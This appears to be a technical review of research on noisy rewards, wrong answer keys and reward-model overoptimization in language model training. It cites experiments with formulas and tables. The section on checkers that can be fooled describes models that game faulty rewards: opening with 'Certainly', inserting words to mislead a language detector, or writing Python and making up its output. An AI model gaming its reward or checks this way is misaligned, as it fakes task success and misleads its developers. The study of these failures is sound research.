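The sign of J determines the direction of learning, and otherwise the checker's errors affect only the speed. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would with a perfect checker. The rate of learning is zero when w equals 1, so a model can't learn from a question it never answers correctly, however good the checker is.

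In this analysis, random errors slow training but don't reduce final accuracy. But real training runs end, and the model may not have caught up by then. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems for two passes through the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, it scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Gupta and Joshi add that with a penalty on KL distance, the endpoint depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

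### Flipping whole groups and flipping single results

The same error rate can do more or less damage depending on which rewards are wrong together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. They flipped test results in four patterns, all at the same rate, and scored the trained models with the uncorrupted tests.

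The mildest pattern flips every result for every response in a group. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, and the group average m becomes 1 − m, while the standard deviation stays the same. The new advantage is

((1 − r) − (1 − m)) / σ = −(r − m) / σ

which is the old advantage with its sign reversed. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is (1 − p) times the correct one minus p times the correct one. That is 1 − 2p of the correct advantage, the same factor as for randomly flipped preference labels. Below 50%, the average update still points in the right direction.

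Flipping rewards independently can change the ranking within a group. Suppose all 16 responses are wrong and each reward is either 0 or 1. Correct rewards produce no update because they are all equal, and the same is true if the whole group is flipped together. If each reward has its own 10% chance of flipping, then 81% of the time at least one response gets a reward of 1, and the update favours responses that were rewarded by mistake.

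Correct responses also lose more of their advantage from separate flips than from flips of whole groups. If only one of the 16 responses is correct, its advantage is 3.87. Flipping whole groups at a 10% rate lowers this to 3.10 on average, while separate flips lower it to 2.28 because the checker also accepts an average of 1.5 wrong responses. When half the responses are correct, the two patterns weaken the advantage by about the same amount. Separate flips should therefore do the most extra damage on questions the model rarely gets right.

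The results at a 10% flip rate fit this account. The table gives each model's best score.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every test for every response in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every response in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

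Flipping results across a whole group lowered scores by less than 1.5 points, while flipping individual responses or tests lowered them by 3 to 4.6. Each figure outside the first two rows comes from only one or two training runs.

Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training. They scored each run by averaging two late evaluations rather than picking the best one.

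| Share of groups flipped | Late score | Difference from correct rewards, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The estimated loss stays within one point up to 20%, but the intervals include losses of nearly three points. The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 test problems, and a new set of problems would add uncertainty.

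Some of the improvement may have come from learning to format answers. Responses without a properly marked block of code received a penalty of −0.25, which the experimenters never corrupted. Even at a 50% flip rate, where the test results carried no information, runs peaked at 0.599 on average, well above the starting score. A smaller experiment on graduate-level science questions also found almost no loss at a 30% flip rate, but correct rewards had raised the score only from 0.540 to 0.600, and each setting had a single run.

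### The dispute over wrong answer keys

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards preserved nearly three quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's possible gain. They also trained the model on answer keys that were supposed to be entirely wrong. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, it scored within 5 points of the same model trained on correct keys, which suggested that accurate keys hardly mattered.

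The wrong keys were answers that the model had given and a checker had rejected. Zhu and Kang examined a sample of 20 and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then compared the supposedly wrong answers against these lists with a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge. They removed 16.4% of the dataset because the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Finally, they checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found no errors, which puts its error rate below about 3%.

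A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys, scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. It also scored 10 points lower on AIME competition problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Zhu and Kang found no share below which the loss disappeared.

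The model trained on wrong keys still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt at a problem. But it did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong, so most of its gain could have come from learning the expected format. Five modified versions of GRPO didn't help much. With half the keys wrong, they all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. One of them adjusts for a known error rate, and the experimenters gave it the true rate.

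A coin flip doesn't use an answer key, so mislabelled keys can't explain why random rewards worked. Its J is zero, so on average it should teach nothing. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that random or wrong rewards activate memorized answers.

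Another explanation involves clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much changing a response's probability can improve the training objective. Plesner and colleagues show that when half the groups are flipped, the expected update is zero inside this limit but can be nonzero outside it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are. Other researchers argue that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and that strong models from other families also improve. The cause is still unsettled, but none of these explanations involves the model learning mathematics from the rewards.

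Zhu and Kang also measured how much real human mistakes in training data lower a model's accuracy. They used BIRD, a dataset for training models to translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. In a sample of 600 items, 372 (62%) needed correcting. One team member proposed each correction and another checked it. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions of the sample. Training on the original version gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy. Because many items in BIRD's own test set are also wrong, they scored the models on a version of the test set that others had corrected independently.

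This experiment nearly follows the basic design of an oracle comparison. It is also the best evidence here about real annotation errors, although it covers only one dataset, which has an unusually high error rate.

### Why similar error rates have such different costs

In the code experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, whereas a wrong answer key in the mathematics experiments produces the same wrong verdict every time. With 48 problems per step and 374 in the training set, each code problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps. At a 20% flip rate, the chance that most of a problem's 33 verdicts are flipped is about 1 in 20,000. At 40%, it is about 1 in 8, which may help explain why the score drops there. With a wrong key, further passes only reinforce the error, as extra labels do when evaluators share a mistake.

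The effect of a wrong key also depends on whether the model ever gives the answer in the key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the model sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. An inactive wrong key rejects every response, so the true and false positive rates are both zero, Youden's J for that question is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. An active wrong key rejects every correct response and accepts the mistake it contains. If 40% of the model's wrong responses make that mistake, J is −0.4 and training makes the mistake more common.

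An average over the whole dataset hides this. If 30% of keys are wrong in this way and the rest are perfect, the average J is 0.58, which looks safe, but training still pushes the model in the wrong direction on that 30% of questions.

Zhu and Kang's keys were active, since they came from the model's own mistakes. The model earned an average reward 149% higher on wrong keys than on correct ones because it was already inclined to give those answers. Its outputs also became less varied, in what Zhu and Kang call a confirmation bias loop. With several attempts per problem, the model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training. Random flips had a different effect in Plesner and colleagues' experiment. At a 40% flip rate, Qwen3 8B solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% after training on correct rewards, but given 16 attempts it solved 89.4% either way. Repeated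 errors seem to have left the model unable to find some correct solutions, whereas random flips only made it less reliable at finding them.

Inactive keys also reduce the gains from training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and replaced some of the keys with text the model was unlikely to produce. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8 before training to 44.5 with 10% of keys replaced, 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%. This loss is surprisingly large if the model merely learned nothing from the affected questions.

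When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer key with a random integer, the model fell 6.7% to 27.8% below its untrained accuracy. A model will occasionally match a random integer by chance, and if only one response in a group of 16 is accepted, it gets an advantage of 3.87. Rewarding wrong answers this strongly may explain the drop, though the experiment didn't test that.

Correct keys elsewhere in the dataset can offset some of the damage. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy rose about as fast on problems with wrong keys as on the others, because skills learned from correct keys carried over. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. They used the early period to repair keys, replacing a problem's key with the model's most common answer if that answer stayed the same over time and kept becoming more frequent. With 50% inactive wrong keys, this raised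 the average score from 36.1 to 44.9, about the level reached with only 10% wrong. The method relies on the most common answer usually being right, so it would be risky on problems where the model often gives the same wrong answer.

How much a model has already learned about a subject also affects how many wrong keys it can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with each model's own most frequent wrong answer, the most harmful kind of active key. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, such as finding the largest island on a map. With up to 30% wrong keys, most models scored nearly as well as they did with correct ones. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even with 70% wrong keys. Qwen's results deteriorated at 50% on graph problems, which are rare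 in the text that models learn from, and Llama's deteriorated at 50% on mathematics and science.

The apparent conflict between Qwen's tolerance of wrong keys and Zhu and Kang's finding that even a few do harm comes partly from emphasizing different comparisons. A model can improve a great deal over its starting point and still score several points lower than it would have with correct keys. Rahman and colleagues emphasize the improvement, while Zhu and Kang emphasize the shortfall, which is the loss caused by imperfect feedback.

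Llama earned nearly the same training reward on mathematics whatever share of the answer keys was wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing answers. A model that memorizes answers without connecting them to its reasoning can learn a wrong key as easily as a correct one. In a related test with only eight training problems, Llama came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model specialized in mathematics took 302. Llama's reasoning often didn't support its correct answers, according to a language model used as a judge.

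To test whether earlier training causes this difference, Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model further, first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model could then improve even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version could not. With the worked solutions but not the mathematical text, the model made no meaningful gain at that error rate. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many other ways.

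Each of these factors has some support, but no experiment here varies only whether errors repeat and holds the model, task and wrong answers fixed. Gupta and Joshi also attribute the disagreement between Plesner and colleagues and Zhu and Kang to the kind of noise. But Plesner and colleagues studied code with Qwen3 8B, and Zhu and Kang studied mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so some of the difference may come from the task or the model. A model's prior knowledge can also override a favourable J. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards flipped, compared with 75.9 with none flipped, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

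### Checkers that a model can learn to fool

An automatic checker's errors can depend on how a response is written, and the model being trained can exploit them. Plesner and colleagues replaced the test suite with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter checker, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter checker, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined to 0.652, which was worse than with 40% of groups flipped at random.

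Both checkers accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were wrong. The smaller checker's rewards kept rising while the score on real tests fell. Each checker had only one training run, and as training went on the two checkers judged programs from different models, so the comparison can't show which property of the smaller checker caused the score to fall.

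Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) built faults into a checker to see which ones cause such a decline. They trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models solved about 20% of these at first and about 90% after training with a perfect checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did an extreme fault that rejected every correct answer written in English. Under that fault, almost no response earned a reward at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic.

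Checkers that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", OLMo learned to open with it and stopped improving at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the checker instead accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python code and make up the code's output instead of doing the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced correct answers.

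Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the perfect checker, of responses that contain the trigger. Rewarding the trigger still encourages some useful behaviour when this average is positive, because these responses tend to be better than the rest, but encourages bad responses when it is negative. How often the trigger appears before training also matters. In tests with many three-token triggers, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common, but tended to disappear before they could do harm if they were rare.

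A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the models ended up performing. In one test, the checker accepted any answer within a fixed distance of the correct one, and learning stalled. Other checkers accepted only the half of that range above the correct answer or only the half below it. They made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because these checkers taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

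Using the perfect checker for one training step in ten was enough for models that would have plateaued to improve after a delay, but preventing collapse required using it for every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers.

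## How the true score rises and then falls as a proxy is optimized

In the code experiments, the smaller checker's rewards kept rising while the programs it rewarded failed more of the real tests. Reward models trained on preference comparisons have the same weakness, which Gao and colleagues first measured systematically in 2022. Tracking the decline with human judges would have required many labels for every model at every stage of training, so they used a gold reward model instead. Most later studies of overoptimization use the same method.

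### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all were smaller than the gold model, much as any reward model is simpler than the people it imitates. The researchers then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

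Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly at first, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Results on individual questions were more erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Given ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", the right answer. Given 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the right answer.

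### Two formulas and where they peak

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for these curves by plotting the gold score against d, the square root of the KL distance. For small changes to a model, KL distance grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary length. Write R for the average gold score, with the starting model at zero. The fitted laws are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

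reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain and b describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method, so their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) with height a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's d and four times its KL distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) with height b e^(a/b − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the peak's d and 7.4 times its KL distance.

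The table below gives a worked example of best-of-n with the invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.2. For comparison, it also shows the gain from using the gold model to select among the n responses, assuming gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| n | KL distance in nats | d | Gain when the proxy chooses | Gain when the gold model chooses | Cost of using the proxy |
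|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The gain peaks at 1.25, at a KL distance of 6.25 nats. The peak is broad. Drawing 100 responses per prompt already gives 94% of the maximum gain, and drawing 60,000 gives only 0.09 less than the maximum. The gain would disappear at d = 5, or 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. The number of samples required therefore keeps best-of-n from going far past its peak. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, and a long run can reach hundreds of nats.

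The last column grows from the start, well before the gold score peaks. A developer who stops at the peak avoids the decline but still ends up with a lower gold score than direct optimization would have given. Gao and colleagues didn't report results for optimizing the gold score directly, so their curves show how much the gold score rose with a proxy, but not how much more it would have risen without one.

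For reinforcement learning, the peak's location is very sensitive to b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 (also invented), the peak is at d = 7.4, or 55 nats, with a gain of 1.48. Lowering b by a quarter moves the peak to about 400 nats and doubles the gain. In the best-of-n example, the same change raises the gain only from 1.25 to 1.67. A small error in estimating b could therefore put the predicted peak of a reinforcement learning run far from the actual one.

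Gao and colleagues had no theory to derive the formulas from, so they tried several and kept those that fitted best. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. A variant with log(1 + d) avoids that problem but extrapolated worse.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. The formula then predicted gold scores well when they extended best-of-n to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the first part of curves they had already seen and check the fit against the rest. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which is inconvenient for developers because they can see the proxy score but not the gold score.

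### How model size, data and a KL penalty move the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. With the language model and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fit every size, while b fell as the reward model grew. Because these changes are smooth, a developer can estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments on small ones.

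Recent experiments with Qwen3 models support the benefit of larger judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained a 4-billion-parameter story-writing model on the verdicts of judges of different sizes. The best judge had 14 billion parameters. The model trained with it reached a peak Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses, 231 points above the peak of the model trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With that lead, the gold model would rate the first model's story higher about 79% of the time.

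The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Going through the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data always helped, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for how the coefficients depended on the amount of data.

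Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a scaling law for the highest gold score a proxy reaches. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses and recorded each proxy's peak gold score. This peak was linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

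The formula comes from treating optimization as a search for the best of many random draws. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't identify anything better than the best of 2M draws. The KL distance K sets a separate limit of √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies. The useful KL distance therefore grows only with log M, so ten times as many comparisons increase it by about 2.3 nats.

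Under this formula, returns diminish quickly. Half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000. The formula fitted nearly as well when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, although for the smallest proxy the data couldn't distinguish √(log M) from log M. There was no obvious threshold near 2,000 comparisons, perhaps because Qwen3 models start training with far more knowledge than small GPT-3 models did.

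Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. They also did not train any language model. Besides best-of-n, they tested only a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates what reinforcement learning would produce.

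Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This was surprising, because one might expect a more capable model to find a reward model's mistakes sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule, and in the story-writing experiments larger models sometimes peaked sooner. With judges that reason before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter model around step 320, while the smaller models were still near their best when the recorded runs ended around step 460. A larger model could peak at an earlier step simply because it covers more KL distance per step, but in Gao and colleagues' runs the larger model covered less.

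Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward is the usual protection against overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. It made runs settle at a shorter KL distance but didn't change the gold score at any given distance. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

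### Goodhart's law and the two parts of the curve

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four forms in 2018, and Gao and colleagues used two of them to interpret their coefficients.

Regressional Goodhart is what happens when the proxy equals the true score plus random noise. Picking the response with the highest proxy score then partly selects for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, a response with proxy score s has an expected gold score of

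s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the noise has a third of the variance of the gold score, the expected gold score is 0.75 times the proxy score, so a response that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected gold score of 3. More selection raises both scores, but the gold score rises more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute this effect to the coefficient a. Proxy scores rose roughly in a straight line with d, and the amount by which a is less than the slope of that line measures how much of the selection was for noise.

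Noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses beyond the range where the proxy is reliable. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will produce answers much longer than any in the training data. They attribute b to this effect. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which fits the idea that they generalize better to unfamiliar responses.

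In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly. They trained the proxy both to score its training responses and to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in them. They classed a response as unsupported if it contained a token that, by these predictions, would not appear at that point in the training data. Unsupported responses became more common during reinforcement learning. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%.

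These figures support the extremal explanation but may exaggerate its effect. Unsupported responses became common late in training, after the language model had spent many steps learning what the proxy overrates. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from selection for overrated responses rather than from unfamiliarity.

The other two forms play a smaller part. In causal Goodhart, a feature such as length correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, so selecting for the feature doesn't improve quality. In these experiments, this would look much like noise. In adversarial Goodhart, the model deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that the laws may break down for more capable ones.

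An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that, depending on the proxy's errors, the true score can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Errors matter when they favour the responses that optimization selects, so a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm.

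### Combining several reward models

When one reward model gives a score that is too high, other reward models may not make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues used this idea in the five-model experiments described earlier, where they compared three ways of combining the scores. The first takes the average. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, so disagreement among the models lowers the reward.

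Suppose all five models give one response a score of 2, while another response gets 1 from four models and 7 from the fifth. The second response has the higher average, 2.2 to 2. The first has the higher worst-case score, 2 to 1, and the higher average after subtracting half the variance, 2 to −0.7. One badly mistaken model can still decide the outcome under averaging, but not under the other two methods.

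The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the proxies had 44 million, and the gold model, which supplied the true scores, had 7 billion. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods avoided overoptimization, whether the labels were clean or 25% of them were flipped. Averaging avoided it only with clean labels. The benefit added to the gains from larger reward models and more data, which is useful because training five copies of an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one.

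Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model and flipped labels, preventing overoptimization took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. This qualifies the finding that a KL penalty is only a form of early stopping. A weak penalty seems to be enough when the reward already discourages responses on which the models disagree.

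Ensembles can detect a mistake only if their members disagree about it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles on human preferences instead of a gold model's, and included reward models that were pretrained separately. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, and several exploits went undetected by every member. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness using an answer key as the oracle. It trained a model on the combined judgements of several language models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell while the combined reward kept rising.

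Ensembles may have done better against the gold model because much of a small reward model's error is random, as the results with flipped labels suggested. Human annotators add consistent biases, such as a preference for longer responses, and every member of an ensemble will learn these biases from the same labels.

### Staying within the training data and collecting new labels

If proxies fail on unfamiliar responses, a developer can either discourage such responses or make them familiar. Dai and colleagues took the first approach. During reinforcement learning, a separate network estimates how much reward the rest of a response will earn. Their method replaces this estimate with the lowest possible value whenever the language model produces an unsupported token, meaning one outside the range the reward model covers. The language model can therefore move far from its starting point as long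 as it stays within that range. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every departure from the starting model, including harmless ones.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B against proxies of three sizes and scored it with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B. With their new method, the gold score rose throughout training at every proxy size and ended higher than with KL penalties, ensembles of four reward models, or a method that caps the proxy score. Most of those alternatives overoptimized. KL penalties of various strengths failed at shorter KL distances than the new method reached without overoptimizing. But the new method can't correct the reward model's mistakes about familiar responses, and Dai and colleagues assume that the reward model has learned those well.

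The alternative is to collect new comparisons of the model's current responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same, each stage gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and k stages together gain

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining thus adds b d log k to the gold score. It leaves the term with a unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise. The formula can't hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit.

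Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of retraining with small Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score dropped below the starting model's once the KL distance passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at large KL distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

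The best approach was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart from the original language model each time. Pooling gives later reward models more data, which would help even if the new comparisons were like the old ones. But training on only the latest round's comparisons, with no increase in data, also prevented the collapse, so recency matters too. Continuing from the previous round's language model worked worst. Once a language model had badly overoptimized, a better reward model usually couldn't repair it. These experiments don't test Gao and colleagues' formula directly, because it assumes short stages and each of these rounds was a full training run that could go past the peak in true score.

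### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three train the language model to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The ratio of a response's new probability to its old one acts as an implicit reward.

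Researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes on human comparisons of summaries, with seven settings for how far a model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 served as the gold judge, comparing each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL distance from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose settings, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, so the decline can begin before training repeats any comparison.

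Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. A quadratic curve in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't favour either formula. GPT-4 judged the outputs, but human annotators supplied the training labels, so part of the decline may come from differences between their preferences and GPT-4's judgments. In a gold-model experiment, the same model supplies the labels and scores the outputs, so this problem doesn't arise.

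The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion was more resistant and hardly overoptimized with IPO. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the language model makes little difference, because in these methods the language model is also its own reward model, and larger reward models overoptimized less in their experiment too.

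Smaller models relied more on length as a sign of quality, but excessive length was only part of the problem, since discouraging long summaries didn't prevent the decline. The same pattern occurs when rewards come from rubrics rather than learned preferences. On a medical task, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

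### How well accuracy predicts a reward model's value

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which it picks the preferred response. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss, a measure closely related to accuracy, would be equally robust to optimization regardless of their size and training data. They found only weak evidence for this.

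Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, or oracle, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For every pair, they optimized one copy of the language model against the gold model and a second copy against the proxy, then divided the second copy's gain in gold score by the first copy's.

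More accurate proxies tended to achieve a larger share of the possible gain. The rank correlation between accuracy and share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy sometimes led to very different results. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy as n increased, while with another it fell for nearly all of them. The correlations may be higher than they would be in real use, because all ten models shared an architecture and most of their labels, and a reward model has much less in common with a person.

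Better test sets improved the predictions slightly. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for reinforcement learning from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. Drawing the test responses from the language model being optimized didn't consistently help, but the quality of the responses in each pair mattered. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one. For reinforcement learning, they contained a very good response and a middling one, probably because the model soon stops producing poor responses under stronger optimization.

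Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between implicit reward accuracy and summary quality for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relationship for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found cases where training with a more accurate judge produced a worse model. It compared judges that state only a verdict with judges that write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But story-writing models trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The models trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60.

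One reasoning judge also became more accurate but less useful between two points in its training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better story-writer.

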